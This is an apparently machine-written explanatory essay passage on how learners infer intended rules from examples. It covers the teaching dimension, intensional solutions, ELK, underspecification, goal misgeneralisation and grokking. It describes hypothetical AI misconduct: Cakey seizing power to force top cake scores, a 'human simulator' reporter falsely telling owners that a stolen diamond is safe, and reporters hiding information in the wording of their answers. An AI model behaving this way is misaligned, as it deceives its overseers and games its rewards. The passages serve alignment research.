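Cards that go left push the specific boundary outwards, and cards that go right push the general boundary inwards. If the setter shows only cards that go left, the general boundary stays at "all cards" forever, which is the problem identified in Gold's theorem. A learner who follows the subset principle acts on the specific boundary, so after three cards he would put the blue circle on the right. He can sort a card without choosing a rule if every rule in the version space puts it on the same side, and the cards on which the rules disagree are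 the ones to ask about.

### Choosing examples in order to teach

A setter who wants the learner to succeed can choose examples that help. If the learner is considering only "sort by shape" and "sort by colour", the blue circle alone shows which rule is intended, while the red circle and the blue square fit both. If the setter picked cards at random, with repeats allowed, the learner would need two cards on average.

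The number of cards the setter has to show depends on which other rules the learner might be considering. The numbers below are for teaching the rule "circles left, squares right".

| How the learner chooses | Cards needed | Cards that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only shape and colour | 1 | blue circle left |
| Always takes the shortest conjunctions, as in the 2021 definition | 2 | red circle left, red square right |
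| Considers any combination of colour and shape for the left pile | 3 | red circle left, blue circle left, red square right |
| Considers all 16 sortings | 4 | every card |

In the 1990s, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns named this kind of count the *teaching dimension*. It is the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out any rule in a set of candidates, even the hardest one to teach. For shape and colour it is 1, and for all 16 sortings it is 4. The learner who takes the shortest conjunctions doesn't exactly fit the definition, since other rules still fit his two cards. Two are enough for him because he chooses the shortest conjunction among the rules that fit.

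Choosing examples well can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. Suppose the rule is "numbers up to 37", and the learner knows only that it has the form "numbers up to k" for some k from 1 to 100. A teacher needs two examples, "37 yes" and "38 no". A learner who chooses which numbers to ask about can find the rule in seven questions by halving the range each time. If the examples are drawn at random from 1 to 100, it takes 150 on average for both 37 and 38 to appear.

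A learner who knows he is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues in which children who saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function of a toy discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the same function happen by accident. The children who were taught seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. That assumption is sensible if the teacher is thorough, but it stops the learner from finding what the teacher forgot or didn't know.

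The teacher has to know which rules the learner is considering. If he believes the learner is considering only shape and colour, he will show the blue circle going left and stop. But if the learner is considering all 16 sortings, eight of them still fit, and half of those put the red square on the left. Anyone who builds training data to separate a wanted rule from an unwanted one faces the same difficulty, because they have to think of the unwanted rule before they can choose an example that excludes it.

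## From the most general rule to the intent behind the task

Even with well-chosen examples, the setter still has to ask whether the learner's rule is the one he meant. Bennett and Maruyama thought that for an intensional solution the answer was yes. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To have an intent is to want outcomes to have a particular quality.
2. People convey an intent by describing that quality, not by listing every outcome that has it.
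3. The intensional solution states what the correct responses have in common, in the least specific terms that are enough to pick them out.
4. Therefore, the intensional solution represents the intent.

Their example is the wish to win at chess. A few general statements about checkmate are enough to explain this wish, so nobody would explain it by describing every game they would count as a win.

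Much of this is right. A helper who knows what quality the setter wants can judge new outcomes and explain each judgment. If someone asks why the blue circle is on the left, a learner with the shape rule can point to its shape, while a learner with a list can only say that the setter put it there. Bennett and Maruyama admitted that a person might intend only to copy a set of actions, but they thought this a less natural use of the word.

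They also held that an agent has an intent if it pursues the intensional solution as its goal. This is almost true by definition, since a learner trying to get the circles to the left intends them to go left. But this concerns the learner's intent, which may differ from the setter's. To reach a conclusion about the setter, the argument needs the converse of its second premise. People who want something can usually describe it in general terms, but a general description of what they accepted may not describe what they wanted.

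In the follow-up paper, Bennett imagined an observer who sees someone confiscate drugs from an addict in her family and infers that she wants to prevent an overdose. Wanting the drugs for herself would also explain her action. The observer chooses the first explanation because he assumes that she is attached to the addict, so he relies on knowledge about her rather than on how general each explanation is.

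### Several equally general rules

After the learner has seen the red circle go left and the blue square go right, the colour rule and the shape rule are both intensional solutions. They can't both represent the setter's intent, because the colour rule puts the blue circle on the right and the shape rule puts it on the left.

Bennett and Maruyama could reply that their claim is about the whole task. Once all four cards are in place, the colour rule no longer fits and the contradiction disappears. But then the learner can't use the claim to discover the intent until his examples are sufficient, and he can't tell from them when they are.

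Sometimes even the whole task isn't enough. Suppose the setter owns only a red circle and a blue square. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both solve his entire task, although he may be thinking only of shape. The difference can't cause a mistake until he buys a third card, so one could say that it doesn't matter before then. Setters usually want help with cases they haven't met yet, however, and for those it matters which quality they had in mind. (Kripke's sceptic about "plus" and "quus" would add that the setter's own thoughts may not settle it.)

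### Limits that nobody mentions

Someone who asks for help winning a chess game doesn't want the helper to bribe the opponent, but would hardly think to say so. Would the helper learn this from examples of wins?

Under the 2021 definition, any response missing from the examples counts as incorrect in the situations they cover. If a bribe was possible in one of the example games and the winner didn't offer it, the rule "win" doesn't fit, and the learner has to add "without a bribe". But the same reasoning would make him reject every winning line of play that the setter didn't happen to show. The definition also doesn't rule out bribes in new kinds of situation. If all the example games were against computers, which nobody can bribe, "win" fits the examples and is weaker than "win without bribing anyone". A learner who prefers the weakest rule will therefore choose "win" and consider a bribe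 acceptable when he plays a human.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives a deliberately silly example of the same problem. Designers train an AI called Cakey to bake delicious cakes by scoring each cake from 1 to 10. When Cakey becomes clever enough, it launches a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. In training, every successful cake got a high score and none came with a coup, so the scores gave Cakey no evidence that a coup was unacceptable.

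The best reply is that the limits are part of the task. The intent was to win fairly, so a win by bribery was never a correct response, and the intensional solution to the complete task excludes it. This makes the claim true as a definition, but nobody has ever written down the complete task. Its rule would have to exclude bribes, threats, drugging and whatever else a resourceful helper might think of. The setter would have to provide an example of each, or rely on the learner already having a concept of fairness.

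*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention as choice with commitment. One role of an intention is to rule out other intentions that conflict with it. A person who has decided to keep his job, for example, won't adopt a plan that would get him dismissed. On this view, the chess player's refusal to bribe comes from his other commitments and doesn't have to be part of his intent to win. A helper who has learned only the intent to win may understand it perfectly and still lack those commitments, so even a rule that represents an intent correctly can be a bad guide to action on its own.

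### What the setter wants and what he would approve

Correct responses also have the setter's approval in common, so the rule "put each card where the setter would approve of it" fits the examples at least as well as "circles left, squares right". With four cards, the two rules agree unless the setter misreads a card. They can give very different answers when the setter can't see everything that matters.

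Christiano and colleagues explained this with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI called the predictor receives camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video will also look good if the actions lead to a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor may well have inferred that this would happen, since it had to predict the video.

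The owners therefore train another component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can provide answers only for cases they understand, and they hope the reporter will also answer harder ones honestly. But two very different reporters would match the answers they provide. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

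| What happens to the diamond | Can the owners label it? | Direct translator: is it in the room? | Human simulator: is it in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the camera | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect false picture | no | no | yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where the owners most need the truth. If the owners mislabel a training case, the simulator will reproduce their mistake and so fit the data better than the translator.

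Choosing the weaker rule doesn't help here, because the two reporters are equally weak, like the shape and colour rules.

Christiano and colleagues tried several other preferences, including one for simple reporters. This could favor the translator, which only has to find a few human concepts in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the predictor may describe the world in terms very unlike ours, such as atoms or fields. The translation gets more complicated as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger, while the human model stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

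They also considered penalising reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The predicted video comes at the end of that computation, so a simulator that needs the video should do badly. In their counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear that the owners will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "yes" at that point.

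Another proposal is to choose the less general reporter. The simulator needs only the videos, so it would work with many different predictors, while the translator depends on the details of one. The owners could therefore penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. But a simulator could pass this test by checking which predictor it is attached to and answering nonsensically if it isn't the expected one. If the predictor is easy to describe, the check is easy to add.

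Bennett argued in 2021 that intensional solutions discard variables that only correlate with success and keep those most likely to cause it. In the vault this would make things worse, because the immediate cause of each label is what a person believed about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels.

A better defence is to restrict the learner's vocabulary. A card-sorting machine that detects only shapes and positions can't represent the setter, so it can't learn "whatever the setter would approve". This works for simple machines, but Bennett and Maruyama wanted a machine that could model people's feelings and intentions well enough to talk with them, and such a machine could become a human simulator.

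#### The problem since 2021

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the centre had already listed. The centre then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

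One winning idea was that honest answers should change gradually. A robber might raise a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. What happens to the diamond hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but the simulator's answer suddenly switches from "no" to "yes". The owners could penalise such jumps. However, the predictor might store its conclusions as sentences, where adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest translator would then have to make sudden jumps too.

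Other entrants proposed training the reporter to give answers that a second AI would find useful. The reporter could make its answers useful to that AI by hiding information in their wording, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

The problem is still open. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic cites the 2021 report and lists eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike tasks with public benchmarks. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes one of its projects on extracting secret knowledge from language models as only "a step towards" addressing the problem. That project uses model organisms, which are models that researchers build to have the property they want to study. The researchers already know the secret knowledge in such a model, so they can check whether a method finds it, which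 the owners of the vault cannot do.

### Jocasta and the mother of Oedipus

Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, but he didn't intend to marry his mother, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's.

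An observer who knew only whom Oedipus married could sum up his aim equally well as "marry Jocasta" or "marry his own mother". Carnap's intensions would tell the two apart if there is some possible state in which Oedipus has a different mother. (Kripke argued that nobody could have had different parents. If so, Jocasta is his mother in every state in which Oedipus exists.)

Ignorance explains why Oedipus had only one of these intentions, but people can also know that two descriptions go together and intend only one of them. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, give three cases:

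- A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and the treatment reduces the chance to 50%. By accepting it, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth. He doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows that he can't have one without the other.
- A citizen intends to pay her taxes. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, but she doesn't intend her money to go on ceremonies.
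- A station has two platforms, and a train leaves each platform every hour. Train (2;13) is by definition the one that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for that number in a pile of 48 tickets. He knows when and where the train leaves, but he isn't trying to sell a ticket for a particular time or platform.

The patient's case is stronger than the citizen's. The two descriptions of the citizen's taxes are equivalent only while the monarch keeps to his customs. The patient's two descriptions are equivalent by arithmetic, yet he intends only one of them. Khaitovich and Özgün explain this by what he controls. He can reduce the risk by accepting treatment, but he can do nothing about the half that remains.

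In their logic, a person intends something to be so if it is true in every possible world in which his intentions succeed and bringing it about at least partly solves the decision problem he is facing. An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein used similar conditions, but represented a decision problem as a division of the possible worlds into groups. The worlds in which the customer gets train (2;13) are exactly those in which he gets the 13:00 from platform 2, so that theory can't distinguish the clerk's two descriptions. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects and specify which statements help to solve each one. "Which number?" and "Which time and platform?" can then be different problems, even though the answer to one settles the other.

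This represents the difference, but an observer can't use it to find the difference, because whoever builds the model has to specify which statements solve which problem. If the two rules agree in every possible case, examples can't reveal the difference either, and neither can counting the states in which each rule is true, because the counts are equal. So an intention can be more fine-grained than an intension.

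When two rules always lead to the same responses, it often doesn't matter which one the learner has. Whether a clerk looks for a train's number or its time, the customer gets the right ticket. But many rules that seem bound to agree do so only because of arrangements that can change. If the railway renumbers its trains, the two methods will lead to different tickets.

The description also affects what someone does when an expected result doesn't happen. The *Primer* lists tracking success as another role of intention, and notes that people need not intend every side effect they expect. In a standard example from Cohen and Levesque, a patient goes to the dentist for a filling and expects it to hurt. If it doesn't hurt, he has no reason to go back. A learner who had seen only painful fillings and took pain to be part of the goal would think the job was unfinished.

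The finer difference may also lie in how the learner's body works. In *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, McGregor (2025) compares the information an agent's internal state carries about its surroundings to an intension, and the exact form of the relation between the state and the surroundings to something finer than an intension. For example, one thermostat might store the temperature and another might store how far the temperature is below 100 degrees. Both carry the same information, so an engineer would have to inspect their internals to find the difference.

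### Inferring a goal from one's own preferences

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a fuller account of how one creature works out what another intends. This account relies much less on generality than the 2021 argument.

Bennett started from Paul Grice's theory of meaning. According to Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends his listeners to believe it, intends them to recognise this intention, and intends them to believe it because they recognise his intention. So a listener has to infer a speaker's intention to understand him. Bennett wanted to explain how a physical creature could do this.

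In his model, each organism has a vocabulary, past experiences, feelings, and preferences that arise from those feelings. Suppose the observer *o* notices that another organism *k* has affected what *o* does. These occasions form an example set for *k*'s intent. Let Γ be the set of goals that would explain them, n(α) the strength of *o*'s own preference for a goal α, and |Z_α| the weakness of that goal. The observer then makes two choices:

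K = the goals α in Γ with the highest n(α)

inferred intent = a goal α in K with the highest |Z_α|

The observer asks what would have made him act as *k* did. He keeps the goals he would like best himself, and uses weakness only to break ties between them. Bennett still held that the weakest goal is the most likely if the observer has no other information. But creatures of the same species usually have some, because they tend to want similar things.

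Suppose two observers watch someone play chess, and three goals would explain the moves. The numbers below are invented.

| Possible goal | Outcomes it permits | Preference of an observer who values fair play | Preference of an indifferent observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by any means | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Win within the rules | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Win within the rules, using the queen's bishop | 5 | 3 | 1 |

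The observer who values fair play rejects "win by any means" and likes the two remaining goals equally, so he chooses the weaker one, "win within the rules". The indifferent observer likes all three goals equally, so he chooses the weakest, "win by any means". Both observers use the same formula, but only the first supplies the limit that the player never mentioned.

Shared preferences can therefore settle many of the cases that generality couldn't. A learner who, like the setter, cares more about shape than colour will favour the shape rule. But if their preferences differ, the method leads the learner to attribute his own wishes to the setter. A machine that valued approval above everything would conclude that people do too.

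Bennett listed five conditions for understanding another organism's meaning. The two must be able to affect each other and have similar feelings, experiences and preferences. They must also be what he calls reasonably performant, meaning roughly that natural selection has made them rational enough to infer goals and plan ahead. He thought that organisms which can read each other's intentions may then find it rational to cooperate, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that their repeated signals could develop into a language. Cooperation can be limited to particular goals, as when two dogs hunt together but compete for a mate.

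The account requires the two organisms' symbols to be "roughly equivalent", with similar feelings and experiences attached to them. Bennett assumed that someone could measure this similarity and set a threshold for it, but he didn't say how. Without such a measure, we can't tell whether a dog, a person from another culture or a machine is similar enough.

### Learners unlike us

Bennett argued that because language models have no feelings, they don't mean anything by what they write, and people who find intentions in their answers are seeing a reflection of their own language. He also thought that training gives the models representations that are too specific. In February 2023 he asked Bing Chat about a little-known person whom different websites linked with different jobs and hobbies. The chatbot concluded that several people of that name lived in the area, each with a different job or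 hobby. This is a good example of failing to see what several descriptions have in common, but one answer from an early chatbot doesn't show how language models in general represent people.

He recommended simulating human feelings in machines and training them to form weak representations. If engineers got the balance of feelings wrong, they might create a machine that meant what it said but that we couldn't understand. We might attribute the wrong intentions to it, or fail to notice that it was acting on purpose. A difference in vocabulary could have the same effect, because an organism can't infer a goal it can't represent.

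Christiano and colleagues also worried about differences in vocabulary, without assuming that feelings were necessary. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Bennett's remedy is to build machines more like us, while the centre's is to find a translation that works even if the machine is very different.

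A critic of Bennett can answer that an observer doesn't need to share a preference to use it. A vet can tell that a cat wants to get out of its basket without sharing that wish. In the formula, one could replace the observer's own preferences with an estimate of the other creature's. Bennett allowed for something like this in 2021, when he wrote that an observer who can't make sense of another agent's behaviour should imagine the goals of a creature unlike himself. But the observer then has to learn those preferences from behaviour, and several sets of preferences may fit it equally well. Having similar needs gives him a good first guess, but that doesn't make them necessary for understanding.

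Many philosophers would also reject the claim that words mean nothing without feelings. Kripke held that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of earlier uses, so a schoolchild can refer to Julius Caesar without sharing any of Caesar's experiences. A language model that learned the name from human writing might belong to the same chain. Bennett could reply that he was asking what a speaker intends by using a name, not what the name refers to. That distinction is fair, but it means his argument doesn't show that a model's sentences are about nothing.

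A learner may correctly infer the setter's intent and still not act on it. The human simulator needs an excellent model of what people believe and might have an equally good model of what they want, but it would still tell the owners that their diamond was safe.

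## How new situations reveal which solution a network learned

A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and nobody can read a rule off them. Researchers therefore usually test a network the way Carnap wanted his linguist to test Karl. They look for a situation in which the solutions that fit the examples would give different responses, and see how the network responds. The blue circle is such a situation for the card learner who has seen two cards and may be sorting by shape or by colour.

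The usual test in machine learning is less informative. Developers hold back part of their data, train the network on the rest, and measure how often it is right on the held-back part. But if nearly all the circles in the data are red, nearly all the circles in the held-back part will be red too, so a network that sorts by colour will score almost as well as one that sorts by shape.

### One hundred copies of BERT

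McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same sentence pairs. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a judgment.

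The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs that none had trained on, and two copies gave the same verdict on about 93% of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs designed to detect copies that answer "it follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which have the same words but different meanings. The table gives the copies' accuracy on four kinds of pair, with invented examples.

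| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object trade places | The cook thanked the waiter. The waiter thanked the cook. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A phrase follows the subject | The cook near the waiter saw the guests. The guests saw the waiter. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "And" joins two objects | The guests saw the cook and the waiter. The cook saw the waiter. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
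| The first sentence is passive | The cook was helped by the waiter. The cook helped the waiter. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing at random would score 50%, so the average copy did worse than chance on every kind of pair in the table. Most copies relied on shared words, but how much depended on a few random starting weights and the order of the examples. Over all the pairs of this type, the copies scored between 5% and 55%, and even the best didn't use grammar consistently.

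McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can stop at many equally good settings of the weights, so the one a copy reaches depends on chance. If each setting is a place on a map, with its error on the training examples as the height, training moves downhill. In later work that fits this suggestion, Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that did relatively well on the shortcut pairs and the copies that failed lie in separate valleys, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

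All 100 copies got the passives almost entirely wrong, which chance doesn't explain, so the copies probably shared a bias. McCoy and two other colleagues had seen both patterns in 2018, when they trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples chosen to fit two rules. For some types, every copy followed the same rule, while for others the copies split. So when the examples fit more than one rule, sometimes the network's design determines which one it learns, and sometimes chance does.

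BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, so we can't infer from these scores how current models would perform. The experiment is still a good reason to train a network more than once before drawing conclusions about what it learns from its training data.

### The same fit and a different forecast

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called the general problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training method is underspecified if it could return many different solutions that do about equally well on held-out data.

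One of their examples is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so the early counts reveal only this difference. If the rate is 0.1 per day, for example, the disease might have β = 0.6 and D = 2, or β = 0.15 and D = 20. In the standard model, the epidemic with two-day infections peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the one with twenty-day infections peaks at about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic and had a program fit both values to the early counts. Its forecasts depended on the value of D at which it started searching, which has nothing to do with the disease. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other information,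 such as how long patients actually stay infectious.

The same happened with real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a formula that predicts a trait can use one of them as a stand-in for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 formulas for the pressure inside the eye, each with different stand-ins. The formulas were about equally accurate for people like the mostly British group they were based on, but their accuracy varied much more for a "non-British" group. A formula's rank in one group was almost no guide to its rank in the other. (The correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.)

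Some networks learn an unintended rule because it fits the data better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information that wasn't in the rest of the picture, so a network that ignored it would have fitted the data less well. This differs from an underspecified task, where the intended rule fits the data as well as the alternatives do.

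Training several copies of a network can expose underspecification, since the copies may respond differently to new situations. But if they all respond alike, the examples may still allow other solutions, because a shared bias could have led every copy to the same one.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. In training, only the coin gave a reward and it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the monsters and ran to the right-hand end,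 usually without collecting the coin.

They found similar behaviour in three other games, and it was consistent when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
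| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The maze with a line closely resembles the card task. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training examples, and the agent followed colour, which is a mistake only if the person who set the task wanted it to follow lines.

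Langosco and colleagues call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in new situations but still acts competently, as though it were pursuing some other reward. An agent that just gets stuck in a new level has failed in a different way. To make the difference precise, they compare how likely the agent's path τ would be on two assumptions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

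p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed ways of moving d

Here η is how plausible each reward or way of moving was beforehand. A larger p_agent means the path looks more like the pursuit of a goal. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for its target's former location was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes too large for more complicated environments, so in the video games the researchers had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

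Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't simply pursuing it, but didn't show what the agent was pursuing instead. Since the coin had always been next to the wall at the end of the level, "go to the wall" also fitted the training. The researchers therefore made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" was a better description than "go to the wall". But the trained system also contained a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward, and the critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The two components had learned different rules from the same training. The test also couldn't exclude "get away from the start", because the agent had always started on the left and this rule would have taken it through the wall too.

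Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent could then reach coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a study with the same name as the game, first trained an agent on ordinary levels, then continued its training on unlabelled levels that had the coin elsewhere and gave no information about reward. The study reports that this agent generalised to the coin.

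In each case, someone had supplied levels in which the coin was not at the right-hand end. Other kinds of variety were not enough. The 2023 study's ordinary agent trained on 100,000 different levels but still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

### A list and a rule in one network

The solution a network uses can also change during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete tables for operations such as addition modulo 97, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

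In their best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of the entries right. They called such delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Before the delay ended, the network behaved much like a mimic, except that it gave wrong answers for the missing entries instead of no answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of small networks that had learned addition modulo 113. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got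 nearly all the other pairs right too.

The rule they found works with circles. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that fixes how far around the circle each step of one goes. The score is 1 if c is the right answer. For 100 + 50 that is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

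A single circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. If k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing these five components from the network, which reduced its performance to chance. Removing the other components improved it slightly.

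Once they knew the rule, they could measure throughout training how well the network did with only the circular components and how well it did without them. They divided the training into three phases:

1. The network memorises the training examples.
2. The circular rule gradually forms, while the memorised answers are still there.
3. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorised answers.

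Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the third phase. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), until then, noise from the memorised answers had interfered with the rule's output. Someone testing the network on new pairs during the second phase would have concluded that it had only memorised, although it had already learned much of the rule. So a network can fail on new situations even if it contains the intended rule.

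#### Why the rule wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma and colleagues, 2023) explains the change by how much weight each solution needs. Because of weight decay, training favours a solution that can give confident right answers with small weights. Memorising takes more weight with every additional example, but the rule takes the same weight however many examples there are. Suppose, to simplify, that memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the rule takes 1,000 units. The rule then takes less weight than memorising once there are more than 1,000 examples. A network with enough examples memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and later changes to the rule because it takes less weight.

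If this is right, a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy on new cases did fall, often to nearly zero, which they called *ungrokking*. Some runs only partly generalised, including one that reached about 70% on new cases with some 2,000 training examples. Networks that already had the rule kept about the same accuracy when their training set shrank to between 800 and 1,000 examples. The researchers suggest that training can find versions of the rule that differ in efficiency, each with its own threshold.

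This explanation does not use Bennett's weakness, which counts the responses a solution permits. A network that gives one answer to each pair permits the same number of responses whether it follows the rule or combines memorised answers with bad guesses, so the two solutions are equally weak, as are sorting by shape and sorting by colour. The preference for small weights is closer to a preference for short descriptions, and it leads to memorising when there are too few examples.

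The network doesn't always find the rule. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their limit on training steps, even when they trained the network on 95% of the table. A formula that is short in algebra can still be hard for a network to learn from unfamiliar symbols.

#### When the switch happens

How long a network takes to generalise depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was close to the smallest workable size, removing 1% of the data made generalisation take 40 to 50% longer. Regularisation, which includes weight decay and other ways of discouraging large or delicately balanced weights, also matters. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay in their million-step run, perhaps because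 training on random batches of examples adds noise that can have a similar effect.

Several studies from 2026 try to turn such observations into formulas:

- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compares 384 training configurations and fits a power law to the time at which generalisation begins.
- *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower limits on the delay for training with regularisation.
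- *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) treats training as a partly random path through the possible weights. The path begins on a thin outer shell, spends a long time near an inner shell of memorising solutions, and eventually reaches a compact core of solutions that generalise.

Network size also affects whether there is a delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from when a network gets 99% of the training examples right to when it gets 98% of the new ones right. If the network generalises as soon as it memorises, or sooner, the delay is zero. The study trains ten networks of each size and looks for the smallest size at which all ten show a delay. *ILDR* (2026) looks for early signs of generalisation in the network's internal representations, which become more compact before accuracy improves.

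If these methods prove reliable, experimenters could use them to decide whether to keep training a network that has so far only memorised. But most of the evidence comes from small networks and puzzles with one exact rule and no errors in the data, so using the formulas to predict when a large language model will stop memorising something would be rash.

Networks that generalise perfectly may still differ internally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same addition task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares how particular circles emerge to a lottery among the network's random starting weights. Two such networks are like programs that compute 2(n + 5) and 2n + 10. Testing the networks on new pairs of numbers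 cannot distinguish them, because both answer all 12,769 pairs correctly.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a language model to state the rule. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "outside". ConceptARC is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

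The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to produce the new grid and state its rule in words. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

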